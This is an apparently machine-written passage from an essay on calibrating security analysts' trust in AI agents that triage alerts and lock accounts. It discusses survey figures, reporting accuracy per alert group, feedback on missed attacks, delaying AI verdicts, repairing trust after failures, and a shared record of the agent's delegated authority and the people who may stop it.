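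Comparing this survey with Strike48's earlier one doesn't help much. In May, Strike48 (2026) reported that 52% of 100 security leaders didn't trust agents' output enough to let the agents act autonomously, and 57% feared that agents could act on incomplete data. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Strike48, 2026) reports that 71% of them worried about unintended actions. Strike48 says deployment has since risen from 36% to 74%, but its May announcement describes the 36% as having agents in production "for a single use case". If that meant exactly one use, the comparable later figure would be lower, at 25%. The two surveys also had different respondents, and distrusting an agent's output is a broader complaint than not trusting it enough to let the agent act alone.

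### Correcting misplaced trust

The easiest way to correct people's trust in an AI system is to tell them how accurate it is on each task. When an analyst opens an alert, the screen could show the system's accuracy on that kind of alert and the number of cases behind the figure. The number of cases matters because six correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy of about 26% to 88%.

Analysts can't tell from an accuracy figure, even a correct one, which verdicts are wrong. Analysts in the phishing trial knew the figure and still missed attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Stating accuracy works best when it is given for groups of alerts narrow enough for analysts to treat each group differently.

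Feedback on outcomes can also correct trust, but analysts rarely hear about missed attacks. Suppose 1% of the alerts the system dismisses are real attacks, and one in ten of those comes to light. An analyst who sees 200 dismissals has an 82% chance of hearing about no mistakes. If 5% were real attacks, she would still have a 37% chance of hearing about none, and she might trust the system more after each quiet week.

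The SOC can fill this gap by telling analysts, within a week or so, what its random checks of dismissed alerts found. It should report the correct dismissals too, because a bulletin that contains only errors makes any system look bad.

Another method is to hide the AI's verdict until analysts have judged the alert themselves. Singh and colleagues cite research suggesting that delaying an AI's output can reduce over-reliance but may lead people to reject good advice. If a first judgement adds two minutes to each of 200 daily alerts, the SOC also needs almost seven more analyst hours a day. It therefore makes sense to hide the verdict only for a sample of ordinary alerts and for actions that could do serious harm, such as isolating a server. New analysts need this method more than others. A recent recruit in Hahn and colleagues' study started investigations with an AI tool to get an approach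 and thought the tool could help train other newcomers. It may well, but someone who always sees the AI's analysis first gets little practice at forming her own.

After a serious failure, some analysts may reject everything the system produces, while others carry on as before. The operational manager should tell them promptly what went wrong, which alerts it affected and what authority the system has lost. If a VPN change caused ten wrong account locks, analysts have good reason to doubt the system's verdicts on travel alerts but no new reason to doubt those on malware. The ten locks should stay in the record, marked as having one cause, so that nobody mistakes them for ten separate faults.

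A convincing explanation or an apology from the vendor might restore trust before anyone has fixed the fault. The manager should publish the result of the new test along with the explanation, and restore the system's authority only if it passes. None of these field studies tested a way to repair trust, so this advice rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

### One record for executives and analysts

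Executives and analysts should read the same page for each delegated action. In December, the example company's record might look like this.

| Item | Account locks after impossible-traveller alerts |
|---|---|
| Current authority | Locks at once, and an analyst reviews every lock |
| Limits | Ten locks an hour. Payroll staff's accounts need approval in the last week of the month |
| Version in use | The one approved in July. The CISO rejected an update in November |
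| Latest 100 locks | 49 thefts, 47 wrong locks, 4 unresolved |
| Latest 100 dismissed alerts investigated | 1 theft |
| Staged thefts flagged | 93 of 100 |
| Planted errors that analysts rejected | 31 of 40, in March |
| Time to release a wrongly locked account | Median 12 minutes, longest 38 |
| Last loss of authority | Two weeks in September, after a VPN change |
| Who may stop the system | Any analyst on shift |
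| Who may restore its authority | The CISO |

This page shows an executive that the system locked out 47 honest employees, which a monthly total of "100 accounts secured" would have hidden. It also shows an analyst who mainly remembers the wrong locks that slightly more locks stopped thefts than locked out honest employees. The two may still disagree about whether preventing those thefts justifies the lockouts, but they can discuss that without first arguing about how often the system is wrong.

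The page also shows where the evidence is old or limited. Analysts were last tested with planted errors in March, so nobody knows whether nine months of mostly routine reviews have made them less careful. Finding one theft in 100 dismissed alerts means the true rate could still be more than 5%. The four unresolved locks should be listed separately, because counting them as thefts would make the system look more accurate than the evidence supports, and leaving them out would hide how often investigators can't tell.

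The operational manager can keep the record, but because the manager has a stake in the results, someone outside the SOC should check a few entries against the original cases each quarter. Analysts should be able to open the cases behind any number and challenge how they were recorded. If an analyst thinks a lock recorded as a theft was triggered by an employee on holiday, the entry should go back to "unresolved" until an investigator settles it.
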